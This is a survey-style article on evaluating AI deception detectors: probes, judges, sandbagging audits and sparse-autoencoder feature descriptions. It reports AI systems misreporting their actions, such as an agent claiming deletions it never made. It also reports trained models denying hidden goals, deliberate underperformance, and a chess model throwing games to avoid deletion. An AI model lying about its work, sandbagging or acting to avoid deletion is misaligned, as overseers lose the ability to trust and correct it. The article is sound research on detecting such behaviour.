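A probe can have an excellent AUROC and still miss most lies at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated applications, such as email and online shopping, and put them under pressure with broken tools, query limits or orders from an apparent authority. An automated auditor compared each agent's report with the record of its actions. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota and deleted no emails, but reported deleting all the eligible ones.

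The team tested a probe for explicit false claims on 37 Gemini runs that contained one and 295 that didn't. The AUROC was 0.979. They then set thresholds by how often the probe flagged neutral turns, where a turn is one step of an agent's run:

| Neutral turns flagged | Runs with false claims caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

An AUROC of 0.979 still means that, on average, about six of the 295 other runs score above a run with a false claim. A strict threshold depends on the highest-scoring negatives, and here it was higher than the scores of most runs with false claims.

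The 0.979 lies within the range that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported, but their recall at a 1% false positive rate was at least 95%. Part of this gap in recall is likely because they set their threshold on ordinary chat, whereas neutral turns are probably much more similar to the turns in which agents make false claims. The studies also used different models and kinds of deception. With only 37 positives, the true recall at the strictest threshold could plausibly be between about 10% and 34%.

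Zhang and colleagues also had no access to Gemini's activations, so they fed its transcripts to GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trained the probe on that model's activations. GLM was reading about a false claim rather than making one. The probe may be useful for checking reports against the record with little compute, but its results are not evidence of whether a model's own activations reveal that it is lying.

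### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built a test in which the transcript doesn't show whether a model is lying. They used *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so that they can study it. Each one has a hidden goal, such as fabricating citations in answers about AI safety, and has learned to deny it. The researchers asked two of these models about a goal that only one of them had. Both denied having it, so only the model with the goal was lying. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning because it might have revealed which one was lying.

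A monitor that reads only these transcripts can do no better than chance. The probe had an AUROC of 0.995, and at the chosen threshold it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. The lies and the honest denials are about the same hidden goal, which rules out the explanation that the probe reacts to text about deception. That explanation fits many earlier results.

The training data probably helped. The team avoid the question of intentions and define their target as a *knowing falsehood*, a statement that the model believes to be false. Their training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts, and in each one the conversation itself shows whether the final reply is false. About three-quarters of them add a follow-up question to an existing conversation, and the researchers fill in the reply:

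| First answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Is the reply false? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | No |
| Honest | No | Yes |
| Deceptive | Yes | Yes |
| Deceptive | No | No |

Neither an earlier lie in the conversation nor the word "Yes" predicts the label by itself, so the probe has to combine the two. The last row is an honest confession, the kind of text that set off the Llama probe. The researchers also balanced the labels exactly and controlled for transcript length and number of messages. The strongest result came from a small neural network that combines activations from several layers and many tokens, which is still much larger than the usual probe. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the success is due to the training data and how much to the probe.

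None of this training data depended on hidden goals, so the probe was not just recognising familiar examples. But the two denials came from different models, so the probe could be detecting some other difference between the models.

In a related test, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the model the same and varied the goal, asking each of eight model organisms about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last, which was supposed to underperform in mathematics. The team argue that this model may not have believed it had the goal when they asked. Once they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, and they support it with another method of reading activations. Still, a failure in such a test can always mean either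 that the probe is wrong or that the model doesn't believe what its trainers intended.

The cases in this test were also fairly clear, because the researchers used a separate monitor to read the models' reasoning and kept only the lies that it flagged and the honest denials that it didn't. A model that had only partly learned its goal, or whose reasoning was ambiguous, would probably be harder to classify. The negatives were all honest denials of a hidden goal, so the results don't show how often this probe would flag the fiction and the truthful spokesperson that the standard probe had trouble with.

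Detecting a lie may not require reading the model's activations. The team compared the probe with a simple alternative, which asks the model whether it responded truthfully and compares the probabilities it assigns to admitting and denying a lie. A model that would deny lying may still give an admission a somewhat higher probability after a lie than after an honest answer. Across the eight models, the median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. The model's computation evidently contains information about the lie, but the probe showed no clear advantage in extracting it.

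### Lies about what a model believes

Models with artificial goals are unusual, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested ordinary beliefs. They asked models multiple-choice exam questions and kept those that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. They sampled up to 16 responses per question to collect pairs in which one response followed the hint and the other gave the model's original answer. None of the responses mentioned the hint. They then asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint.

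Both the probe and the model's own probabilities separated the two kinds of response almost perfectly for Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters, but less well for the smallest models. Establishing what a model believes first is better than assuming that it believes whatever is true. However, the text is more informative here than in the denial test, because someone who knows the subject can often tell which answer is right and so guess which one the model believed.

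Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often make false statements. All four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But a language model from another developer labeled the responses by reading them, so an outside reader can tell from the text which ones are deceptive. The researchers also discarded every response that this judge scored between 10 and 90 on a 100-point scale of deceptiveness. The test therefore compared blatant falsehoods with fully truthful answers, and its results can't be expected to hold for the evasive or partly true answers in between.

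One failure involved a model trained to treat business customers and free users differently. When the system prompt said that the user was a business customer, the model steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and denied doing so. With free users, it behaved like the original model. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers with a 2% false positive rate. At the same false positive rate, it flagged only 2% of the denials when free users asked about the same goal. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would therefore have found almost no sign of the goal, even though the model would still mislead business customers.

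## How do lie detectors fare on lies and decoys chosen to be hard?

Lie detectors usually do much worse when researchers remove the incidental differences between lies and honest answers, or test on kinds of lies missing from the training data. Some of these results are hard to interpret because researchers often can't be sure that the examples they label as lies really are lies.

### Telling models apart instead of lies

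If a test takes its lies from one model and its honest answers from another, as Hollinsworth's denial test did, a detector may learn to tell the models apart. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, a 2026 workshop paper by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, reports a case of this in detecting *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, for instance to hide a dangerous ability. The detector was a probe on embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a text. It caught 89% of the deceptive texts when the deceptive and honest texts came from different models, and 2% (95% confidence interval 0% to 8%) when both came from the same model.

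The team found the cause by comparing honest answers from one model with honest answers from another. Neither set contained deception, so a lie detector should not have been able to tell them apart, but the probes did so with high accuracy. They had learned to recognise which model wrote a text, which worked nearly as well in the mixed test as recognising deception. Unlike a blind baseline, which withholds information from the method, this check removes deception from the data. It requires no new lies, so any evaluator with honest answers from two models can run it.

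Sandbagging and ignorance both produce wrong answers, so an honest mistake is a hard negative for a sandbagging detector. Lin's team found that a monitoring method, in which a trusted model reads the answers and rates how suspicious they are, confused honest mistakes with sandbagging. The suspicion ratings had a correlation of −0.66 with correctness. They recommend that evaluators compare lies and honest answers from the same model, control for correctness, and always run the honest-against-honest check.

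Another method caught 67% of the sandbagging at a 5% false positive rate, so the answers do contain some usable evidence. *Same Question, Different Lies* describes the method, which is to ask a question in several wordings and compare the answers. The errors should be much the same each time if the model can't answer the question, but may vary if it is sandbagging, because it then has to choose a wrong answer for each wording.

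### Decoys in an auditing game

An evaluator who suspects sandbagging usually has to judge a model as a whole. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested how well investigators can do this. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden cue. The other three were *decoys*, benign models that the red team had designed to look suspicious. One overused double negatives, another occasionally switched languages while reasoning, and the third was a copy of a small Llama model with inactive layers added to make it look larger.

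The investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes. They classified one of the five models correctly. They wrongly flagged all three decoys as sandbagging and named one of the actual sandbaggers as the only model fit for deployment. They put a 95% probability on the padded Llama sandbagging, although they had the original Llama as a trusted reference. They had expected a model of that apparent size to be more capable. Their stated probabilities may be exaggerated, since the rules required at least 90% to get credit for catching a sandbagger.

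In an earlier practice game with simpler models, including decoys without odd habits, the investigators made no false accusations, clearly identified one of the two sandbaggers, and were moderately suspicious of the other. A report on that game alone would have made the same kinds of method look much better.

The deception probes were arguably the best evidence in the first phase of the main game. Across many tests, they gave high scores to the sandbagging model that the investigators cleared. But double negatives also set off the probes, as the red team had expected, and the investigators didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. The decoy that switched languages also seemed to have high probe scores compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but this effect disappeared when the team later used a larger, more varied set.

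In a second phase, the investigators could also train the models. Training on one correct example of a test restored full performance in a sandbagging model they had earlier cleared, which exposed it. But the method also raised one decoy's score on a science test by 10 percentage points, and in the end they classified two of the five models correctly. Later analysis showed that the method would have worked on the other sandbagger's weak task, but they ran out of time to try it. One team and ten models across the two games are too few to estimate error rates. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that a genuinely deceptive model might be easier to catch, because it would probably have to reason about when and how to underperform.

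*Introspection Adapters* (2026) later reported some success on the two sandbaggers with a small add-on that trains a model to describe its own learned behaviour. With the add-on, these two reported sandbagging more often than other misaligned models that don't sandbag. A harder test, and one more relevant to an investigator, would be to measure how often the three decoys report sandbagging.

### One judge, two sets of lies

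In November 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench, an attempt to collect more varied lies. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, according to *Red Team*, a call for new datasets from Cadenza Labs, which was involved in the work. Its seven datasets cover models' lies about the world and about themselves. In some, the prompt encourages the lie, and in others the model learned it in training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) summarises the results for two leading families of detector as near chance in many settings.

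Cadenza Labs and its partners then ran a competition, Aletheia's Quest, in July 2026. According to Cadenza Labs' official page, *Aletheia's Quest*, nine independent teams supplied the datasets, and the final ranking depends on average AUROC over datasets that entrants never see. Entrants could check their detectors on two validation sets, Iris and Notus. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, led for most of the month and published an account. The table averages the figures from that account over three models.

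| Detector | AUROC on Iris | AUROC on Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge, a small language model that reads the transcript | 0.961 | 0.556 |
| Best baseline probe on activations | 0.746 | 0.543 |
| EleutherAI's entry, transcript only | 0.966 | 0.885 |
| EleutherAI's entry, with access to the model's internals | 0.987 | 0.903 |

The baseline judge scored almost perfectly on Iris but barely better than guessing on Notus. Anyone who tested only on Iris would have concluded that a simple prompt solves lie detection, and would have seen almost no difference between the baseline and a far better detector. EleutherAI's own scores may be somewhat optimistic because its team submitted many versions to the same two sets.

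The EleutherAI team did not know what either set contained, so it could only guess at the reasons for the gap. It describes Notus as having several difficult scenarios. In the practice data, the lies were mostly simple false claims about the world, such as that Somalia is a type of pasta. A judge can catch these by checking the facts, without any evidence of what the other model believes. EleutherAI's improved judge first answers each question without seeing the reply, then has the reply split into separate claims. The large improvement on Notus suggests that many of its lies were also checkable, though less obviously.

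A further experiment shows how well a judge can detect lies using only its own knowledge. It used 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. The same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer, followed every question. This reply is a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the rest, so judges can't tell which it is from the wording. Three judges still reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether a judge could answer the question itself gave an AUROC of about 0.82, because models trained on similar text tend to know the same things.

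This method can catch some lies and could work in practice. But it can't help when a model lies about its own goals or past actions, and in EleutherAI's tests the judges did no better than chance on denials that couldn't be checked against an outside answer.

Once its validation scores neared the maximum, the team found that two entries could differ by a few thousandths in validation score and still behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of lie. It therefore assembled 28 test sets with 6,168 examples in total, including factual lies, secret-keeping, sandbagging and concealment by agents. Each of the five linear probes it tested did very well on some sets but scored significantly below chance on at least one other, which a validation average would not have revealed.

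### Training on more realistic lies

Perhaps detectors fail on new lies because researchers train them on artificial ones, such as text that a model didn't write itself. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, with support from Anthropic. They collected about 200,000 examples from models put under pressure in 12 settings. In one, a chess-playing model reads in its prompt that developers will delete it if its rating gets too high, and then picks a worse move. In another, a star marks a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and the model chooses that option and justifies it without mentioning the star.

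The team trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. On the kinds of lie in the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On kinds of lie absent from the training data, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than a suitable prompt achieved without training. More varied training data didn't help, and most of the gain came from the first 400 examples.

How well the detectors did on new kinds of lie depended on how similar these looked to the lies they were trained on. Training on one kind of claimed inability helped with deliberate chess mistakes, where the model also plays down its ability, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. In the published chess example, only the lying conversation includes the threat of deletion, so a detector could do well on such pairs by recognising the threat. Some honest responses must have been harder to tell from lies,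 since only 37% of the responses in one group of role-play scenarios were lies.

A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a prompt and no training. This is encouraging, but GPT-5 assigned the labels after reading the same conversations with some extra information. The score therefore partly measures how well Qwen3-235B predicts GPT-5's judgments.

GPT-5's review changed about 25% of the original labels, which had been assigned automatically from signs such as a changed answer. Many of the changes were in tests of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user. Adding the user's opinion to a question can make a model switch answers at random, and the automatic method labeled a switch as sycophancy even when it matched the opinion by chance. The new labels are better but still uncertain. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the kind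 of lie, and the human checked at most ten cases of each kind.

### Checking that the model believes otherwise

A model trained to say that the sky is green isn't lying if it has come to believe this or says it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues, also at the AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of openly available models trained to deceive or underperform. They found little evidence that most of these models believed the opposite of what they said. Taylor's team had written that its own sandbagging models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". If so, a lie detector that fails to flag them is not necessarily wrong.

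Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 new models that reason in writing before they answer, and kept a lie only if the reasoning showed the hidden belief. One model believes that its user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender if asked. The honest examples are the same model's answers to similar questions on which it has no hidden belief, such as the user's age. A detector therefore can't separate the lies from the honest answers by recognising the model or the format of the question.

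The table compares median results on these models with results on lies that a prompt induced the same underlying models to tell. Guessing scores 0.5 on both measures.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
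| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The standard probe, which learns from paired instructions, still ranked trained lies above honest answers 75% of the time, but at its threshold it did little better than guessing. That threshold was set on ordinary chat, so a better one might recover some of the lost performance.

Training explains only part of the drop. When the team put the secret about the user's gender in an ordinary Qwen model's prompt instead, the standard probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were still close to chance. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these prompted lies, so training probably did make the lies harder for it to detect.

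A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning, which made the positives easier for this judge than for the other detectors. Cooney's team point out that any such test is somewhat circular, because researchers can't label something as a lie without a way to detect it. The test therefore leaves out any lie that no current method can detect.

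Cooney's team also found that the code released by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the deception probe's threshold using the scores of individual tokens, whereas the paper describes using the average score of each response. After the team corrected this, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73%.

### When the label itself is uncertain

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have the confidently labeled examples they need to evaluate deception detectors. The paper is concerned with *strategic deception*, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Whether a response counts as strategic deception therefore depends on the model's beliefs and goals as well as on what it says.

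A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then go out and play. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. To tell which, an experimenter could check whether the dog behaves differently when the owner is clearly sceptical. Researchers can vary a model's situation in a similar way, but a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably just learned a reflex.

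Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is lying. One prompt from MASK, an honesty test that Hopkins's team also drew on, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it wrote its response like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and voice. MASK would label this response dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed the situation was real. When they asked it who had most likely written such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers.

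A prompt can also change what a model believes. After a MASK scenario, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. When the prompt simply stated that it was Qwen, a rival model, Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise. Smith's team think Gemini may really have believed it. If so, researchers who label a response as a lie because it contradicts what the model said elsewhere would be mislabeling an honest answer.

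Similar problems affect Liars' Bench. In one of its datasets, a user says that the correct answer to an exam question would help them build a weapon, and a wrong answer counts as a lie. When Smith and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3 27B, it often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was being deliberately unhelpful, which suggests it wasn't trying to deceive the user. Cooney's team had another model check the answer key for Llama's responses in this dataset. That model's answers differed from the key for 13% of the responses labeled honest and 34% of those labeled lies, so some of the supposed lies may be correct answers.

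Wrong labels can make a good detector look worse than a bad one. Suppose a quarter of the examples labeled as lies are really honest, and a perfect lie detector scores them like the other honest examples. Its AUROC will be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If every example labeled as a lie comes from a prompt that applies pressure and no other example does, a detector that recognizes only pressure will get 1.0.

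Smith's team consider several ways around the problem and find none sufficient. Researchers can try to detect statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its intentions, as Cooney's team and Liars' Bench do, but they still have to establish what the model believes. They can base their labels on the model's written reasoning, but any deception that the model doesn't write down will then be labelled honest, and a detector that catches it will be scored as making a false positive.

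Agents may provide better evidence, because their actions can contradict what they say. If an agent sees its code fail a test and then reports that the code works, it at least had the relevant information. But Smith and colleagues warn that behaviour in realistic settings can have many explanations, and a false report may be a habit that training happened to reward.

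## Do explanations of a model's features survive close counterexamples?

Probes and lie detectors need labelled examples, and researchers often can't be sure of the labels. *Sparse autoencoders* split a model's activations into thousands or millions of *features* without using labels. A language model then writes a short description of each feature, such as "harmful requests". A safety auditor could search these descriptions for something worrying without deciding in advance what to look for. But researchers usually test the descriptions against random text. When one team instead used text that activates a similar feature, the descriptions' advantage over guessing fell by roughly a third.

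### How a feature gets its description

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that re-expresses the activations at one point in the model. Its encoder turns the activations for a token into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder produces an approximation of the original activations from that list, and the SAE is trained to make the approximation accurate while keeping few numbers nonzero. Each place in the list is a feature, and the feature is *active* on a token when its number isn't zero. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one idea.

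A million features are too many for people to describe by hand, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) automated the process in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of text and collected short passages that activated each feature. Llama 3.1 70B read 40 of these passages, with the active tokens highlighted, and wrote a description of the feature. A scoring model then used the description to sort 100 new active passages (the positives) from 100 inactive ones (the negatives). In one version of the test, *detection*, the scorer judges whole passages. In the other, *fuzzing*, it judges whether marked tokens fit the description.

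### Why a vague description can pass

Suppose a feature is active only on clauses that limit liability. One passage in 10,000 contains such a clause, and one in 50 is legal text of some kind. A scorer given the description "legal text" accepts every legal passage and nothing else. Given the description "clauses that limit liability", it recognises 95% of the clauses and wrongly accepts 5% of other legal passages. The table shows the balanced accuracy in this invented example.

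| Description | Random inactive passages | Inactive legal passages |
|---|---|---|
| "Legal text" | 99% | 50% |
| "Clauses that limit liability" | 97% | 95% |

The vague description scores better on random passages because so few of them are legal text. Only one legal passage in 200 activates the feature, so the description is a poor guide to it. Small tests are even less likely to expose this problem. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) used ten random inactive sentences per feature, and in this example a sample of that size would have an 82% chance of containing no legal text. Random sampling is still common. *DECODE* (2026), a November study of how automated descriptions fail, also drew its inactive examples at random.

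*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covered every use of "stop" still got a high score under an older method that depends mostly on recall. Paulo's team designed detection to give inactive passages more weight, but they acknowledge that the choice of those passages still needs work.

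### Text that activates a similar feature

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compared random and closer negatives in an appendix. They trained SAEs on eight language models and took 100 active features at random from each. Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral Small 24B each wrote descriptions of the features and scored the other's descriptions. For each feature, they gave the scorer up to 50 active passages and 50 random inactive ones. In a harder test, the inactive passages came from places where a feature with a similar decoder direction was active. The table gives the average AUROC.

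| Model under study | Qwen describes, random | Qwen describes, similar feature | Mistral describes, random | Mistral describes, similar feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
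| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The score fell for every model, and some differences between models disappeared. With Qwen's descriptions, Gemma 2 9B led GPT-2 by 0.08 on random passages, but the two were level on the closer passages.

The choice of negatives also affects the evidence for the paper's main proposal, which is to remove one dominant direction from the activations before training an SAE. The main text reports that this improved the descriptions of the 100 most important features in five models, as measured on random passages. For Qwen 2.5 7B, with Mistral writing the descriptions, the AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.699 on random passages but barely changed on similar-feature passages, going from 0.625 to 0.621. With Qwen writing the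 descriptions, all five models improved on both kinds of passage. The correction probably helps, but random negatives alone would have made the evidence look more consistent than it is.

These were small SAEs trained on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, so larger ones might get better descriptions. A score of 0.68 doesn't distinguish between a vague description, a weak scorer and a feature with no clear meaning. An auditor can reasonably take such a description as a hint about a feature's general subject, but should check it against related text before relying on the details.

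Several features can also share one description. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that human experts had labelled and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features. These came from two models and many layers, so the label may be accurate for each of them, but saying that a model "used its plural-nouns feature" doesn't identify which one. In a safety audit, two features labelled "deception" could respond to different things, such as stories about liars and the model's own false statements.

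McCann proposes a test that would expose this. The evaluator picks a feature's closest neighbours, then compares passages that activate only the feature with passages that activate only a neighbour. A description that fits both equally well should score about 0.5. McCann has not yet run the test on automated descriptions, and it would need about 32 times as many scorer calls as a single detection score. Delisle and Tan's harder passages are similar, but the ones that activate the feature may also activate the neighbour.

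### Close classes in explanations of image classifiers

The scorecards for image classifiers showed the same weakness when the negatives came from similar classes. Each scorecard is a simplified version of a small network, the *surrogate*, that Tredowicz and colleagues trained to copy the classifier's decisions. The table shows how often the surrogate rejected pictures that the classifier rejected.

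| Pictures | Beagle | School bus |
|---|---|---|
| Most other pictures | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Other dogs, or other road vehicles | 92.7% | 87.4% |
| The five most similar classes | 33.5% | 71.3% |

Other dogs made up about 11% of the negatives in the main beagle test but accounted for 34 of the surrogate's 41 false positives. Because most of the negatives were easy, simplifying the surrogate into a scorecard barely lowered balanced accuracy on that test, from 99.2% to 98.6%. But on the five classes most similar to beagles, which include bassets and foxhounds, the scorecard correctly rejected only 16% of the pictures, about half the surrogate's rate.

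An explanation that fails on close cases can mislead people about those cases. In a user study, participants learned three scorecards and then predicted the classifier's answers for new photos. They were right 60.4% of the time overall, but only 30.0% of the time on photos where the scorecard disagreed with the classifier. An auditor who trusts a simplified account of a safety filter could make the same mistake on borderline requests. These disagreements don't show how good the classifier itself is.

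### A score from counting marks

Even the number of marks in a passage can reveal the answer. Chen studied fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features and their descriptions. In an active passage, the site's program marks the tokens where the feature reaches at least 30% of its peak activation. An inactive passage has no such tokens, so the program marks others. It calculates the average number of active tokens per active passage, rounds up, and marks that many tokens in each inactive passage. This average also counts weakly active tokens, so inactive passages usually get more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 for active passages.

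A rule can therefore answer "no" whenever a passage has the negatives' number of marks, and "yes" otherwise. Over 1,001 runs for GPT-2 features, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without reading the description or the text. The language models whose answers Neuronpedia had stored scored 0.838. The rule needs to know the negatives' number of marks, but a version that simply looks for the largest number in each run still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, where the language models scored 0.844. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's published code.

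The counting rule is a blind baseline, so its success means that a high score on these passages is not by itself evidence that a description is good. Its success doesn't show that the language models were counting marks. Chen built new negatives whose marks had the same distribution as those in the positives. The bound on surface cues implies that no rule based on marks alone could beat guessing on this new set. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001.

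In a separate test on 49 features, another scoring model predicted how strongly each feature would activate on each token. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it had the right description and 0.013 when it had another feature's, so it was clearly using the descriptions. But another feature's description is an easy distractor. If a feature responds to liability clauses, "legal text" would beat a description of cake recipes despite being too broad.

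Researchers mostly use these scores to compare SAEs or ways of writing descriptions, and Chen's results do not show that the published rankings are wrong. Chen could rescore one published comparison, in which an SAE with about 131,000 features beat one with about 16,000 by 0.03. Removing the cue changed that gap by 0.004. A further test found no evidence that the position of active tokens had distorted the ranking of features, but the test may not be sensitive enough. When Chen added a position cue to the data for half of the features, the test missed it in all 200 trials.

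An auditor could therefore still use the scores to decide which descriptions to check first, provided the scores all come from the same test. Comparing scores from different tests is riskier, because *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that test settings affected scores more than SAE design did.

### Good descriptions of untrained models

A description can be accurate without referring to anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the parameters of the Pythia models, a family of open language models, with random numbers. They trained SAEs on the resulting activations and scored descriptions as usual. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores were further apart for smaller models.

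This is probably because even a random network treats a given word fairly consistently, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on that word. Scores fell to near chance when Heap's team removed this consistency by feeding the trained model fresh random noise for every token. The features of random models were mostly active on one or a few tokens, while those of trained models covered a wider range in later layers.

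Closer negatives might not help here. If a feature is active only on the word "return", the description "the word 'return'" is correct and should survive any counterexample. A high average score is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses when it decides to refuse or deceive. Heap and colleagues claim only that these average scores don't show that SAEs find more in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing more there.

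In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or kept the decoder close to its random start, and trained the rest. Descriptions of the resulting features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. The partly random SAEs also scored close to ordinary ones at finding known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The features weren't arbitrary, since the trained parts could still adapt. But an auditor can't use scores like these to confirm that an SAE's directions are the model's own.

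People can see patterns in random directions too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which annotators looked for a common theme in sets of sentences. They found one in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated a single coordinate of a model's activations, 82% of those that most strongly activated a random direction, and only 14% of sets of random sentences. One coordinate had three confident and incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection of text. An auditor who writes a description from one kind of text should therefore test it on another.

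Some measures do distinguish trained SAEs from random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used photographs annotated with what they show. One measure, TAPAScore, dropped to near zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations. Comparable annotations would be much harder to produce for a concept such as an intention to deceive.

### Relevant text that leaves a feature inactive

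If a feature's description is "harmful requests", an auditor may assume that the feature is active on all harmful requests. Passages that activate the feature can't confirm this, and a random sample of inactive passages will rarely include a harmful request. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) therefore gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 activating passages for each feature and asked it to write ten new ones like them (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*). A feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new passages that activate it. The method doesn't use the feature's description, so a bad description can't lower the sensitivity score.

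The team studied an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with description scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 were active on a fifth or fewer. Human judges saw 62 new passages that had failed to activate their features, mixed with genuine active passages. They rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the feature's known examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones, so bad writing by GPT-4.1 mini did not cause most of the failures.

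About 6% of well-described features had low sensitivity. That figure may not hold for the whole SAE, because the team excluded about four-fifths of the features they sampled for being too rare or often inactive on shortened versions of their own passages. Average sensitivity was lower in SAEs with more features. For an auditor, activity in a well-tested "harmful requests" feature can be useful evidence that a request is harmful, but inactivity is weak evidence that it is harmless unless somebody has measured the feature's sensitivity.

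Descriptions can also be too narrow. *FADE* (2025) discusses one that scored 0.77 in another group's evaluation, although the feature was also active on tokens the description didn't cover. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the most strongly active passages were good at excluding inactive text but missed more of the weakly active passages. Descriptions based on the full range of activity caught more of these but were sometimes too broad. An auditor who wants to know everything that activates a feature should therefore ask for results at several levels of activity.

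Predicting when a feature is active is also different from predicting how it affects the model's output. Paulo's team found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words about reputation when they activated it, even though its detection score was only 0.6, barely better than guessing. Among the features they tested, those with higher fuzzing scores tended to have slightly less predictable effects. An auditor who discards low-scoring features could therefore miss some that influence behaviour, and one who wants to switch off a "deception" feature would have to test the effect of doing so directly.

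## Do tests for training-data membership detect membership or the date of a text?

In the best-known tests for training-data membership, the dates in a text were nearly enough to tell whether a model had trained on it. When researchers instead choose the trained-on and held-out texts at random, low-compute methods do little better than guessing on most text, although they detect membership much more easily for some kinds, such as curated mathematics problems.

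### Members and non-members

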